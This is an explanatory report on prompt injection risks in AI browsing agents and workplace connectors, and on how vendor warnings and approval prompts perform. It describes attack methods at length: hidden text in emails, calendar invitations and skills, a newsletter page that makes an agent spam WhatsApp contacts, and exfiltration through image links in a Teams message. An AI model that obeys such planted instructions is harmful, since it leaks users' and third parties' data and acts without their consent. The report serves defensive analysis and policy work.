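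Anthropic's course for administrators encourages them to enable connectors early. It calls enabling a first connector for a group "one of the higher-leverage moves in a rollout", because a team with live data has more reason to use Claude. The same lesson recommends starting with read access for the groups that need it. It suggests withholding write access until a workflow has demonstrated the need and the person responsible for data risk has signed off. This advice is sensible, but it means the administrator decides on write access after read access has already made the product popular.

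Withdrawing access is harder than granting it. Anthropic notes that widening access doesn't disrupt members' work, while narrowing it breaks the workflows they have built. The benefits of a connector are also easier to count than the thefts prevented by keeping it off, which leave no record. OpenAI's admin console, for example, shows how widely a workspace has adopted ChatGPT.

Refusing a connection can also move the risk to where the administrator can't see it. If the company won't connect ChatGPT to work email, Ana might link her work mailbox to her personal ChatGPT account, where none of the company's settings apply. OpenAI can block this for Enterprise customers, but only if they ask its support team, and only for new connections to a list of supported apps. If Ana linked her mailbox before the company asked, it stays connected.

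## Warnings to people who use browsing agents

People who use a browsing agent on a personal account have no administrator to choose the agent's settings. Apart from the vendor's safeguards, these users' protection depends on what the vendor has told them about the risk and how they respond.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell users

OpenAI puts "Elevated Risk" labels on a short list of features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. The labels were meant to make the guidance already in its products consistent wherever a feature appears. In Codex, the label is on the settings screen where a developer can give the agent internet access, along with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. On the same screen, the developer can limit which domains Codex may contact and which kinds of request it may make, instead of refusing access altogether.

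OpenAI says it will remove a label "once we determine that security advances have sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". It names no test, attack rate or outside reviewer, so users can't tell from a label's removal how far the risk has fallen. OpenAI also expects to change which features carry the label. A feature may lack one because OpenAI judges it safe or because OpenAI never labelled it.

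Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* is a longer warning about a browser extension that lets Claude click and type on websites for the user. Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk for such tools and describes an innocent-looking email with invisible text that tells Claude to fetch the user's bank statements. Fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeed in its internal tests, which combine techniques known to be effective, but Anthropic says the risk is not zero because new techniques may appear. After giving advice, it says under the heading "Your responsibility" that users remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including messages and purchases.

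Some of this advice conflicts with the way Anthropic promotes the extension. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* recommends it for internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals, which Claude can reach through the user's existing logins. On the safety page, Anthropic strongly advises against using it with work accounts that hold sensitive company data, or on sites that contain other people's personal information. Many internal dashboards hold both kinds of data, so an employee who strictly followed the safety page would have to give up much of what the announcement recommends.

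### The attacks behind the warnings

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers and extensions with AI agents in January and February 2026. The same-origin policy stops one website from reading or changing another in the same browser. For example, a news site can show another company's advert in a frame, but the advert can't read the page around it. A browsing agent can undo this separation because it may read both the page and the frame and then type what it read into either.

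The agents in Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Perplexity's browser Comet all read frames embedded from other sites. In Atlas, Roesner and Kohlbrenner got an outer page to steal data from a frame, and a frame to steal data from the outer page. The same thefts were possible in principle in the other three, but those agents refused to follow the researchers' planted instructions. The researchers kept these instructions simple, so the refusals are weak evidence that the agents would resist a skilled attacker.

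Agents that could do less were safer. Firefox's agent received only the text of a page, without any frames, after the user clicked a button asking for a summary. Claude in Chrome could run its own code on a page, and both Claude and Atlas's agent could read passwords that appeared on screen as dots. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, and Microsoft's Edge was among the safer products, but the test pages are public, so anyone can check the result.

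Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by publication. The paper also lists Perplexity among the companies that had not replied, but the University of Washington says the company declined the report.

In August 2026 the security firm Zenity presented more damaging attacks at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas. Its researchers had planted instructions in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. SC Media reports that one invitation let them take over a computer through Comet in about five seconds. They also made Claude's extension send phishing emails without the user's knowledge and made Gemini in Chrome delete servers from an Amazon cloud account. Copilot in Edge opened a malicious site that ran malware in the background.

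Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* describes an attack on Atlas that began when the user asked it to sign up for a newsletter. The sign-up page contained hidden instructions for the agent to open WhatsApp, where the user was already logged in, and send every contact a request to sign up for the same newsletter, so the attack could spread.

Zenity found more than 20 problems in the products of five vendors. Google was the only one to patch everything Zenity reported, according to SC Media. Perplexity fixed the flaw that gave Comet access to files on the user's computer. Vendors other than Google said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, didn't think them worth fixing or had seen them before. According to Gulf News, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now cover browsing in the ChatGPT app. Atlas closed four days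 after the talk.

The press accounts disagree about which product did best. SC Media singles out Chrome with Gemini, while Gulf News reports that Atlas had the most robust protections. Zenity sells security for AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers*, 2026), so it had every reason to show its most dramatic results on stage. Its demonstrations prove that the harms in the vendors' warnings can happen, but they don't show how often.

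### Advice that people can and can't follow

| Advice | Can a user follow it? | Effect on an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stay logged out, or use a separate browser profile without sensitive accounts | Yes, by setting it up once | The agent can't use a login it doesn't have |
| Keep private information off the screen | Yes, by remembering each time | The agent's screenshots contain less to steal |
| Make requests specific | Yes | Little, if hidden text adds a task of its own |
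| Use only trusted sites | Partly | Keeps out some hostile pages, but not hostile text on good sites |
| Review actions before approving them | Only when the agent asks | May stop an action the user recognises as wrong |
| Watch for strange behaviour and stop the task | Rarely in time | May limit the harm |

A browser profile is a separate set of logins, history and settings. If Ana gives her agent a profile in which she has never logged into her bank, hidden text can't make the agent use her bank login. This protects her even if she doesn't recognise the attack or is away from her desk. In Zenity's attack on Atlas, the agent couldn't have sent the WhatsApp messages from a profile that wasn't logged into WhatsApp.

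Anthropic suggests keeping banking, healthcare and government accounts out of the agent's profile. Email probably belongs at the top of that list. SC Media reports that Zenity's researchers got Claude into accounts protected by one-time codes by having it wait for the codes to arrive in the user's mailbox. Many websites also let people reset a forgotten password by email. An agent that can read a user's mail may therefore be able to get into accounts that the user kept out of its profile.

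Advice to stay on trusted sites is harder to apply, because users trust a site based on who runs it, but hostile text can come from anyone who can write there. Ana may have good reason to trust her calendar, but a stranger can send her an invitation with hostile text in it. Anthropic tells users to avoid sites with content from unknown people. Taken literally, this rules out most of what a browsing agent could do, including using webmail, social networks and any shop with customer reviews.

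Users can't make up for this by looking at the page. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) reports an experiment in which 186 people looked at screenshots of a mobile app that contained faint text near the top, and nine more used the app on their own phones. None of the 195 noticed the text. After the researchers told them where to look, 37.1% of those with screenshots still couldn't see it. Text on a web page can be even harder to find, since it may be in the page's code and never appear on screen, or the site may show it only to an AI agent, as Ayush Paul's coffee shop site did.

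Anthropic asks users to watch the agent and stop it immediately if it changes the subject, opens unexpected sites or requests sensitive information. Someone watching Atlas sign up for a newsletter might well have wondered why it was opening WhatsApp. But many people use an agent so they can do something else, and five seconds is not long to understand what is happening and find the stop button.

People can't stay alert for something that almost never happens, so the rarity of successful attacks makes them harder to watch for. Suppose that one task in a hundred exposes the agent to a planted instruction, and that 0.08% of these instructions work. One task in 125,000 would then be hijacked, and a person who gave the agent ten tasks a day would wait about 34 years, on average, to see it happen. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and a determined attacker may succeed much more often than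 0.08% of the time.

Anthropic advises users to review Claude's proposed actions before approving them. The extension's side panel now starts in "Automatically approve" mode, in which software checks each action and Claude stops for the user only when something needs approval. Users who want to review every action have to change the setting.

### From seeing a warning to doing something safer

For a warning to work, users have to see it, understand it, believe that it applies to them, and have something safer to do instead. Losses at each step compound. If 24% of users see a warning, and 80% of those who remain get through each of the other three steps, about 12% act on it.

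Older research on security warnings gives little reason to expect better figures from a routine notice. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from 2007 to 2010 as evidence that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent permission requests tire people and lead them to behave less securely. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds findings from the same period that few smartphone users paid attention to or understood permission screens when installing an app, and that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

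Warnings can work, but Akhawe and Felt concluded in 2013 that the effect of a browser warning depends strongly on its design. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) summarises the research as showing that security dialogs succeed when they are clear, accurate and "opinionated", meaning they recommend a choice. A browser's full-page phishing alert can do this because the browser has identified a particular page as dangerous and can offer a way back. But when Anthropic warns people about browsing agents in general, it doesn't know which page will attack them, or whether any will.

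In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of warning in an experiment with 303 people, most of whom used AI daily or frequently. Each participant did three tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, without knowing that the researchers had arranged an attack on the agent. One group saw a disclaimer at the start, a second saw a small reminder beside every answer, and a third got an alert that stopped the work when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

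Of those with the disclaimer, 8.6% said yes or weren't sure, compared with 20% of those with the reminder and 25% of those with the alert. Only 2.7% of the disclaimer group could correctly describe what had gone wrong.

The disclaimer failed in large part because only 24% of that group noticed it. Anthropic's safety page may do worse, because users have to look for it on a help site. OpenAI's label is better placed, on the screen where the user makes the decision. Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw a similarly placed warning in Claude's extension. It began "HIGH RISK" and continued, "Claude can take most actions on the internet now." However, both warnings appear when someone changes a setting, and the user may not encounter a hostile page until weeks later.

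Anthropic's email example is the clearest part of either company's guidance. It shows where hostile text might be and what instructions it might contain, while the label "Elevated Risk" does neither without the explanation beside it. Users may still overestimate what they know. In a study by Li and colleagues, participants who said beforehand that they were confident of spotting problems with AI noticed attacks no more often than the rest (8.0% against 8.9%).

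Some participants unexpectedly took the warnings as proof that the system was well protected. One said the security alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who had seen reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. Anthropic's page could have the same effect, since it describes seven safety measures and reports a very low attack rate alongside the warning. Leaving these facts out would be wrong, but a hurried reader may remember little besides them.

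Believing in a general danger did little to help people notice attacks either. Participants in Li and colleagues' study rated a medical task as the most serious of nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

How useful an alert was depended on how hard it was to check the agent's work. In a task where the agent wrote a cover letter, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. In the email task, where the hijacked agent sent private information to the attacker and deleted the evidence, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Rereading a letter takes a minute, but finding out whether an agent has sent and then deleted a message takes much longer. Of the nine tasks, the email task is the closest to what a browsing agent does in a logged-in account.

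These results need some caution. Every alert in the experiment was for a real attack, whereas a vendor's alert would miss some attacks and raise false alarms, which lead people to ignore it. Participants worked with invented mailboxes, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own. The paper also gives group sizes of about 100 people each in one place but 183, 60 and 60 in the results tables. If the tables are right, the difference in results between the reminder and the alert is three people. The evidence that a disclaimer at the start does very little is stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

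No published study appears to have tested OpenAI's labels or Anthropic's notice on users. Either company could test this by showing different versions to different people and counting how many set up a separate profile or limit which sites the agent can visit.

### People supervising an agent

Even if warnings shown before a task mostly fail, users might still catch an attack while the agent works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people supervising an agent on web pages with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share the user's data. Participants could watch each step and take over at any time, much as users could with OpenAI's Operator, an earlier browsing agent.

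Supervision helped people and agents avoid the manipulation more often, but it also narrowed what people looked at. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative 66% of the time when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when they did the task themselves. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and they often missed actions while doing so.

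The designs in this study were in plain view, but most planted instructions are hidden, so people supervising a hijacked agent would be less likely to find the cause. However, a message sent to every WhatsApp contact is easier to notice than a ticked box. Tang and colleagues suggest showing on the page itself what the agent has read and is about to do, so that users don't have to divide their attention.

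People's sense of safety is a poor guide to how well they supervise an agent. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking an agent's programming work, measures users' confidence in their checking separately from whether they found and fixed the planted defect. A vendor that asked customers whether they felt informed about prompt injection would learn only about their confidence.

### Whether users can make an informed choice

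OpenAI argues that AI products are more useful when connected to the web and to people's apps, and that some users may be comfortable with the risk and should be able to decide for themselves. This is reasonable, because someone who uses an agent to compare train times in an empty browser profile has almost nothing to lose. Removing the feature for everyone would take it away from that person in order to protect people whose agents can access their email.

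Willison objected, when writing about Notion's connectors, that ordinary users can't judge the danger. The objection applies more strongly to an agent that can reach any website. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025), he credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement and support article to the risks, but repeated his expectation that the whole idea of a browser-agent extension is "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". Disclosing the risks doesn't reduce them, and Willison holds that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

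The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they are about different decisions. To choose which accounts an agent can reach, Ana needs to know only that it might do anything in them, and a good warning can tell her that. She doesn't need to recognise an injection. She can't spot an attack during a task, just as most people in the experiments couldn't, and no wording is likely to change this. OpenAI's argument is therefore sound for choices that users make in advance, but it doesn't support a product whose safety depends on users staying alert.

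Even when a warning comes in advance, users need some idea of how likely the harm is to make an informed choice. OpenAI's label doesn't tell them. Anthropic publishes a rate, although it comes from the company's own tests. The rate also has different implications for a user and a vendor. In the earlier example, one person would expect one hijacked task in 34 years and might sensibly accept that risk. A million such users would have about 80 hijacked tasks a day. Only the vendor can see that total, and no individual user has any reason to consider it.

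Security researchers who have tested these products tend to advise against using them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write in their paper that relying on users to pay attention is not an effective strategy, and they recommend avoiding these browsers for now. On their project page, they more mildly advise caution, particularly with Claude in Chrome. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", and that even relatively savvy users shouldn't trust an agent with a browser that holds their credentials.

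### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner recommended that organisations' security chiefs block AI browsers for now. An organisation that does so responds to a warning by withdrawing the feature from its own employees. Its software enforces the block, so even employees who never read a safety page are protected. The block lasts until the organisation lifts it, even if the vendor changes its labels.

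In *Agentic Browser Security*, Wiz agrees that Gartner's advice fits a security-first approach but worries about creating a "Department of No" that stifles innovation. Wiz also quotes the security specialist Kane Narraway, who thinks blocking is probably right today and that companies should plan for when it is no longer an option. The evidence since December, including the Washington and Zenity findings, has mostly supported Gartner. Google was the only company to patch everything Zenity had reported to it.

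On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic lets administrators switch off Claude in Chrome for everyone or limit it to a list of approved sites. It recommends a restrictive list for organisations that handle sensitive data. An approved site can still display a stranger's text, which could contain an injection, but the list reduces the number of sites a hijacked agent can visit.

A block is also harder to maintain than it was when Gartner gave its advice. Atlas was a separate program that an IT department could forbid by name. Its successor is built into the ChatGPT desktop app and also comes as a Chrome extension, so a company that blocked only Atlas has not blocked OpenAI's browsing agent. Google and Microsoft have built agents into Chrome and Edge, which many employees already use, so an administrator has to find and switch off the feature without removing the browser.

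## Asking the user to approve each action

Unlike a general warning, an approval prompt appears when the agent is about to act, names the action, and holds it until Ana answers. If she refuses, the software doesn't send the email, even if the model has already followed the hidden text. Copilot Cowork is Microsoft's agent for office tasks, and the company's *Explore how Cowork works* describes approval as the part of it "that matters most for trust".

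An approval prompt can stop an attack only if it appears for the harmful action, describes that action accurately, and gives the user enough information to judge it. Cowork's prompts partly meet these conditions. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, users see a preview of an email or Teams message before Cowork sends it, and a risk level for medium-risk and high-risk actions. The button names the action, for example "Send" or "Post", and users can open the technical details before deciding.

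### Messages that Copilot Cowork sent without asking

According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asked permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. But in May 2026 PromptArmor found that Cowork sent these messages without asking when the recipient was the user. Users had no setting to change this. The exemption looks sensible, because a message to oneself normally reveals nothing to anyone else.

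PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that used it. The victim had uploaded an 81-line skill, five lines of which were malicious. When the victim asked for a recap of the week's work, Cowork followed those lines and collected download links that work for anyone who has them. It then sent the victim a Teams message with the links embedded in image addresses, so opening the message sent the links to the attacker's server. The attack worked in all five trials, and Cowork's display of its own steps never showed the message's contents.

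The exemption depended on who would receive the message, but the leak was caused by that person opening it. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the victim had asked for a recap, and a preview of one containing an invisible image would probably have looked fine.

PromptArmor advised administrators to block file downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links regardless of what the user approves. But this greatly restricts employees, who can then open those files only in a browser and can't print or sync them.

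Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026), last updated in August, lists the actions that need approval, including payments, account changes and "actions involving other people, such as sending emails or messages". Messages to oneself don't involve other people, so the exemption for them would still fit this wording.

For scheduled tasks, Microsoft may ask for the necessary approvals during setup so that the task can run unattended. The user then approves actions before the agent has read the material it will act on. A user who approves a weekly summary email on Monday can't take account of a hostile document that arrives on Thursday.

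### What people can tell from a prompt

Even when an agent asks the user to approve a harmful action, the request may not show the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a user who checks both will find nothing wrong.

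The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people in each group. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
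| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People given more information approved fewer unsafe requests, although they also refused slightly more legitimate ones. It is uncertain whether spelling out the consequence works better than listing the same facts in order. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower when the consequence was spelled out, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people shown either of the two fullest prompts approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

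These volunteers' only task was to review requests, half of which were bad. An office worker who sees one bad request a year, in the middle of other work, is unlikely to do as well.

The software must also be able to work out an action's consequence before it can tell the user. A hijacked agent can't be trusted to describe its own action, so the researchers' system recorded what the agent did and traced where each file came from. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the user would have seen no sign of the rest.

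Commercial approval prompts often give users little information about the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, an April 2026 study of incidents in which agents mishandled files, found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 31 reports, the study found fault with prompts that showed a command without its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

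### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to start approving prompts without reading them after seeing many. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity identify it as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely practitioners check an agent depends partly on trust and time pressure. The paper advises designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired of the prompts.

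Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes a much larger test of actual behaviour, in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

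Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic says that auto mode, its automatic check on the agent's actions, would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed. By these figures, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, and missed 110, so human review would have added about half a percentage point to the automatic check.

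Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to have lowered the refusal rate, but testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the beginning, so reducing the number of prompts would not by itself have made most of them careful.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Developers working on their own projects might read more closely, so the 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how developers behave at work. But the gap between the testers and auto mode is wide. Even if developers were four times as likely as the testers to refuse, they would still approve nearly half of the dangerous commands.

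Anthropic also had commercial reasons to make the product change it was justifying. Fewer interruptions let Claude work for longer, and the company says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% on the measure Anthropic chose, and the company gives no figure for how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the tester study.

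Usage data is consistent with inattentive approval but doesn't prove it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful reviewer might approve just as many. Users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they read some requests closely. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

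Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions that used manual approval and 2.4% of those that used auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### Automatic approval as the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it unless they agreed to switch. The mode remained optional at first for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would make the same change the next week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

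For most actions, the automatic check replaces the judgment of a user who is often inattentive. It isn't a deterministic restriction, and Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't eliminate risk. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Apollo Research, an AI safety firm that Anthropic worked with, tested the check with attacks designed to make it fail. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These rates show what a determined attacker might achieve, but they don't apply to ordinary work, where few actions are malicious.

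### What no successes in 720 attempts can prove

Anthropic's other main evidence is the test by Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the three models shared the 720 attempts or faced 720 each, but the published percentages suggest 720 each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its automatic review, had an attack success rate of 19.03%, which matches 137 successes in 720 attempts. No whole number of successes in an equal share of 240 attempts would give that rate.

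If every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* at 720, the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent. A model that recognises a planted email as hostile the first time will probably recognise it the next nine times. If the ten runs always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent attempts, and the bound would be about 4%, which is compatible with one new attack in 25 succeeding.

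The right figure for each model probably lies between the two bounds. Combining the three models' results gives 2,160 attempts but no new scenarios. Both bounds also depend on the scenarios resembling the attacks people will face.

The test is mainly evidence that the models themselves resisted these attacks. It is weaker evidence about auto mode than it seems, because the attacks almost always failed without it. When Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models with no check on their actions, 0.09% of attempts succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to stop.

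Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 rather than any of the models tested. On 27 August, Willison (2026) reported that Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that Rehberger says works 80% of the time.

Willison had accepted on 8 August that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He said he worried more about an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions than about one doing damage by accident.

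A check that stops 89% of accidents prevents most of the damage from them, but the same rate is less reassuring against attackers, who can try something else when they fail. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if someone misdirected the agent.

### Which prompts are worth keeping

People are unlikely to consider each approval carefully when they face a hundred a day. In the experiment with volunteers, the median decision took 33 seconds when the consequence was spelled out. At that rate, three prompts would take less than two minutes, but 100 would take 55 minutes. Anthropic says that Claude Code's prompts could require dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

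Vendors can reserve prompts for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, making a payment, publishing a file or permanently deleting one. If an agent saves a bad draft or moves a file to the wrong folder, an undo button is more useful than a prompt. Reading private data can also be effectively irreversible, because a leak to an attacker can't be reversed, so an agent's first access to a mailbox may warrant a prompt like the one Zapier added in 2023.

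Cowork's "Don't ask again" option skips prompts for similar actions during a conversation. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) recommends that organisations prohibit the option for write actions such as sending email. This is reasonable if Cowork sends three emails a day, because a user who approves one email hasn't seen what the next will contain. If it sends a hundred, users who are prompted every time may only learn to click "Send". Microsoft also offers an "Approve All" button when several requests are waiting, and users can easily approve a bad action along with the good ones.

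An approval prompt should let the user check the action without technical knowledge. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests asking which files, account or host an action will touch, whether it is reversible, and whether it could expose a password or key. A developer may struggle to answer these questions from a long command, and most other people couldn't answer them at all, so the software should include the answers in the approval prompt wherever it can. Research on browser warnings also supports clear, specific messages.

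Approving a plan before the agent starts would replace many small decisions with one. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people engage with them, although they may be rejecting an approach they dislike rather than a danger they see. A plan also can't include an instruction the agent hasn't read yet. Approving the plan therefore helps against prompt injection only if the software detects when the agent departs from it and requests approval again.

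Organisations can test whether their approval prompts still work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. A company could do both for large payments. Ana wants her task finished and works alone, so she has nobody else to ask for a review.

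In the tenancy deposit example, a useful approval prompt would show Ana that the assistant is about to forward three messages from her bank to an address she has never written to, and that she asked only for a summary of a web page. She could check both facts without knowing what prompt injection is. If the assistant had already asked her to approve opening the page, searching her mail and reading each message, she would be less likely to read this prompt.

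## When passing risk to users and administrators counts as mitigation

Suppose Ana approves a confirmation prompt that lets an agent forward her bank messages to a stranger, or uses a browsing agent after reading a warning about prompt injection. The vendor can point out that she had a choice, but that choice may not have made her safer.

A vendor can pass on to users and administrators the decision about how much risk to run, the loss if something goes wrong, or both. A bank passes on only the decision when it lets customers set their own payment limits but still refunds them after a fraud. Passing on risk counts as mitigation only if it lowers the expected harm, which is the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it does. A notice that nobody reads changes neither, although it may help the vendor in a later dispute.

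Whether a measure lowers the expected harm depends on what it is compared with. A mail connector that an administrator has to switch on does less harm than one that is on for everybody, but more than having no mail connector. Vendors tend to compare their controls with an unrestricted product, and critics with a product that lacks the feature.

Supporters and opponents of passing risk to users and administrators both accept that some risk will remain. Supporters argue that people differ in how much risk they accept, that administrators know their own data, and that removing features may push users to less safe tools. Opponents reply that the vendor knows most about the danger, profits from the feature and can change it for everyone at once. Each of these claims applies much more to some features than to others.

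### The case for letting customers decide

The risk differs from user to user. A lawyer whose agent can open client files has far more to lose than someone using an agent to compare train times. The legal scholar Ausness counts personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that may sometimes prevail over safety in product liability law.

However, Ana can accept a risk only for herself, and her mailbox also holds messages from her sister and her doctor. The WhatsApp contacts in Zenity's attack on Atlas hadn't agreed to the risk either. The argument from autonomy is therefore weakest for connectors to email and shared files, where much of the data belongs to other people.

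Administrators know things a vendor can't, such as which folder holds the payroll and which contracts require confidentiality, so they know how damaging a leak would be. To judge the risk, they also need to know how likely a leak is, and for that they depend largely on what the vendor publishes. Their knowledge of the data is also incomplete, because an employee can share a folder with a supplier at any time.

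Removing a feature that people rely on, such as access to work email, could plausibly push them to less safe tools, although nobody appears to have measured how often employees turn to personal accounts instead. This risk is a poor reason to keep minor features, since few people would leave Microsoft 365 Copilot because the buttons in its flowcharts stopped working.

### What the vendor knows, gains and controls

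A vendor runs its own attack tests and can see failures across all its customers. Anthropic, for example, already knew that Claude's link-following could leak data before Ayush Paul reported it. But Microsoft learned about several of Copilot's outbound channels from outside researchers, and no vendor can tell that a file called notes.docx describes a planned merger.

The vendor profits from the feature, but its customers benefit too, and the vendor may still estimate the risk correctly. Its commercial interest matters more because buyers can't easily check that estimate. Hylton (2013) observes that product liability law mostly concerns products whose usefulness is easy to see and whose risks, relative to safer alternatives, are hidden. He expects markets to regulate such products badly because producers have too little incentive to make worthwhile design changes. Browsing agents fit this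 description. Ana sees at once that the agent has booked her table, but she may never find out that it also copied her mail. If the vendor closes an outbound channel to prevent such copying, customers will notice the lost function but can't see the added protection.

A vendor can also change a product for everyone, as GitHub did when it disabled images in Copilot Chat. But that affects the people who needed the feature, so removing it isn't always better than offering a choice.

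Suppose a feature has a million users. A tenth of them value it at €1 a year each, and the rest have no use for it. While it is on, hostile text can exploit it even if the user has no use for it, and each year one user in 10,000 loses €500 as a result.

| Vendor's decision | Value to users | Expected harm | Value minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On for everyone | €100,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Removed | €0 | €0 | €0 |
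| Off by default, and everyone who values it switches it on | €100,000 | €5,000 | €95,000 |
| Off by default, but only half of them find the setting | €50,000 | €2,500 | €47,500 |

With these invented figures, making the feature optional is best if the people who want it can find the setting. If half of them can't, leaving it on for everyone is slightly better. The vendor would do better to remove the feature if each victim lost more than €10,000, because even the people who value it would then lose more than they gained on average.

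In the original version, Ana's expected loss is five cents a year, which doesn't justify even a minute of study. The vendor has good reason to study the problem if it is held responsible for the whole €50,000.

### Defective software under the EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, even if they took reasonable care. It will apply to products that businesses place on the market from 9 December 2026. Member states must also put the rules into national law by that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Under the recitals, which explain the directive's aims, the rules cover software used through the cloud and products that businesses supply free of charge, and AI providers count as manufacturers.

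A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test doesn't depend on what Ana herself believed. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable use, the other products people will use it with, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety.

Under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes reasonable mistakes, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration. Someone facing the fiftieth approval prompt of the day is in a similar position, so a vendor could find it hard to argue that careless approval was unforeseeable misuse.

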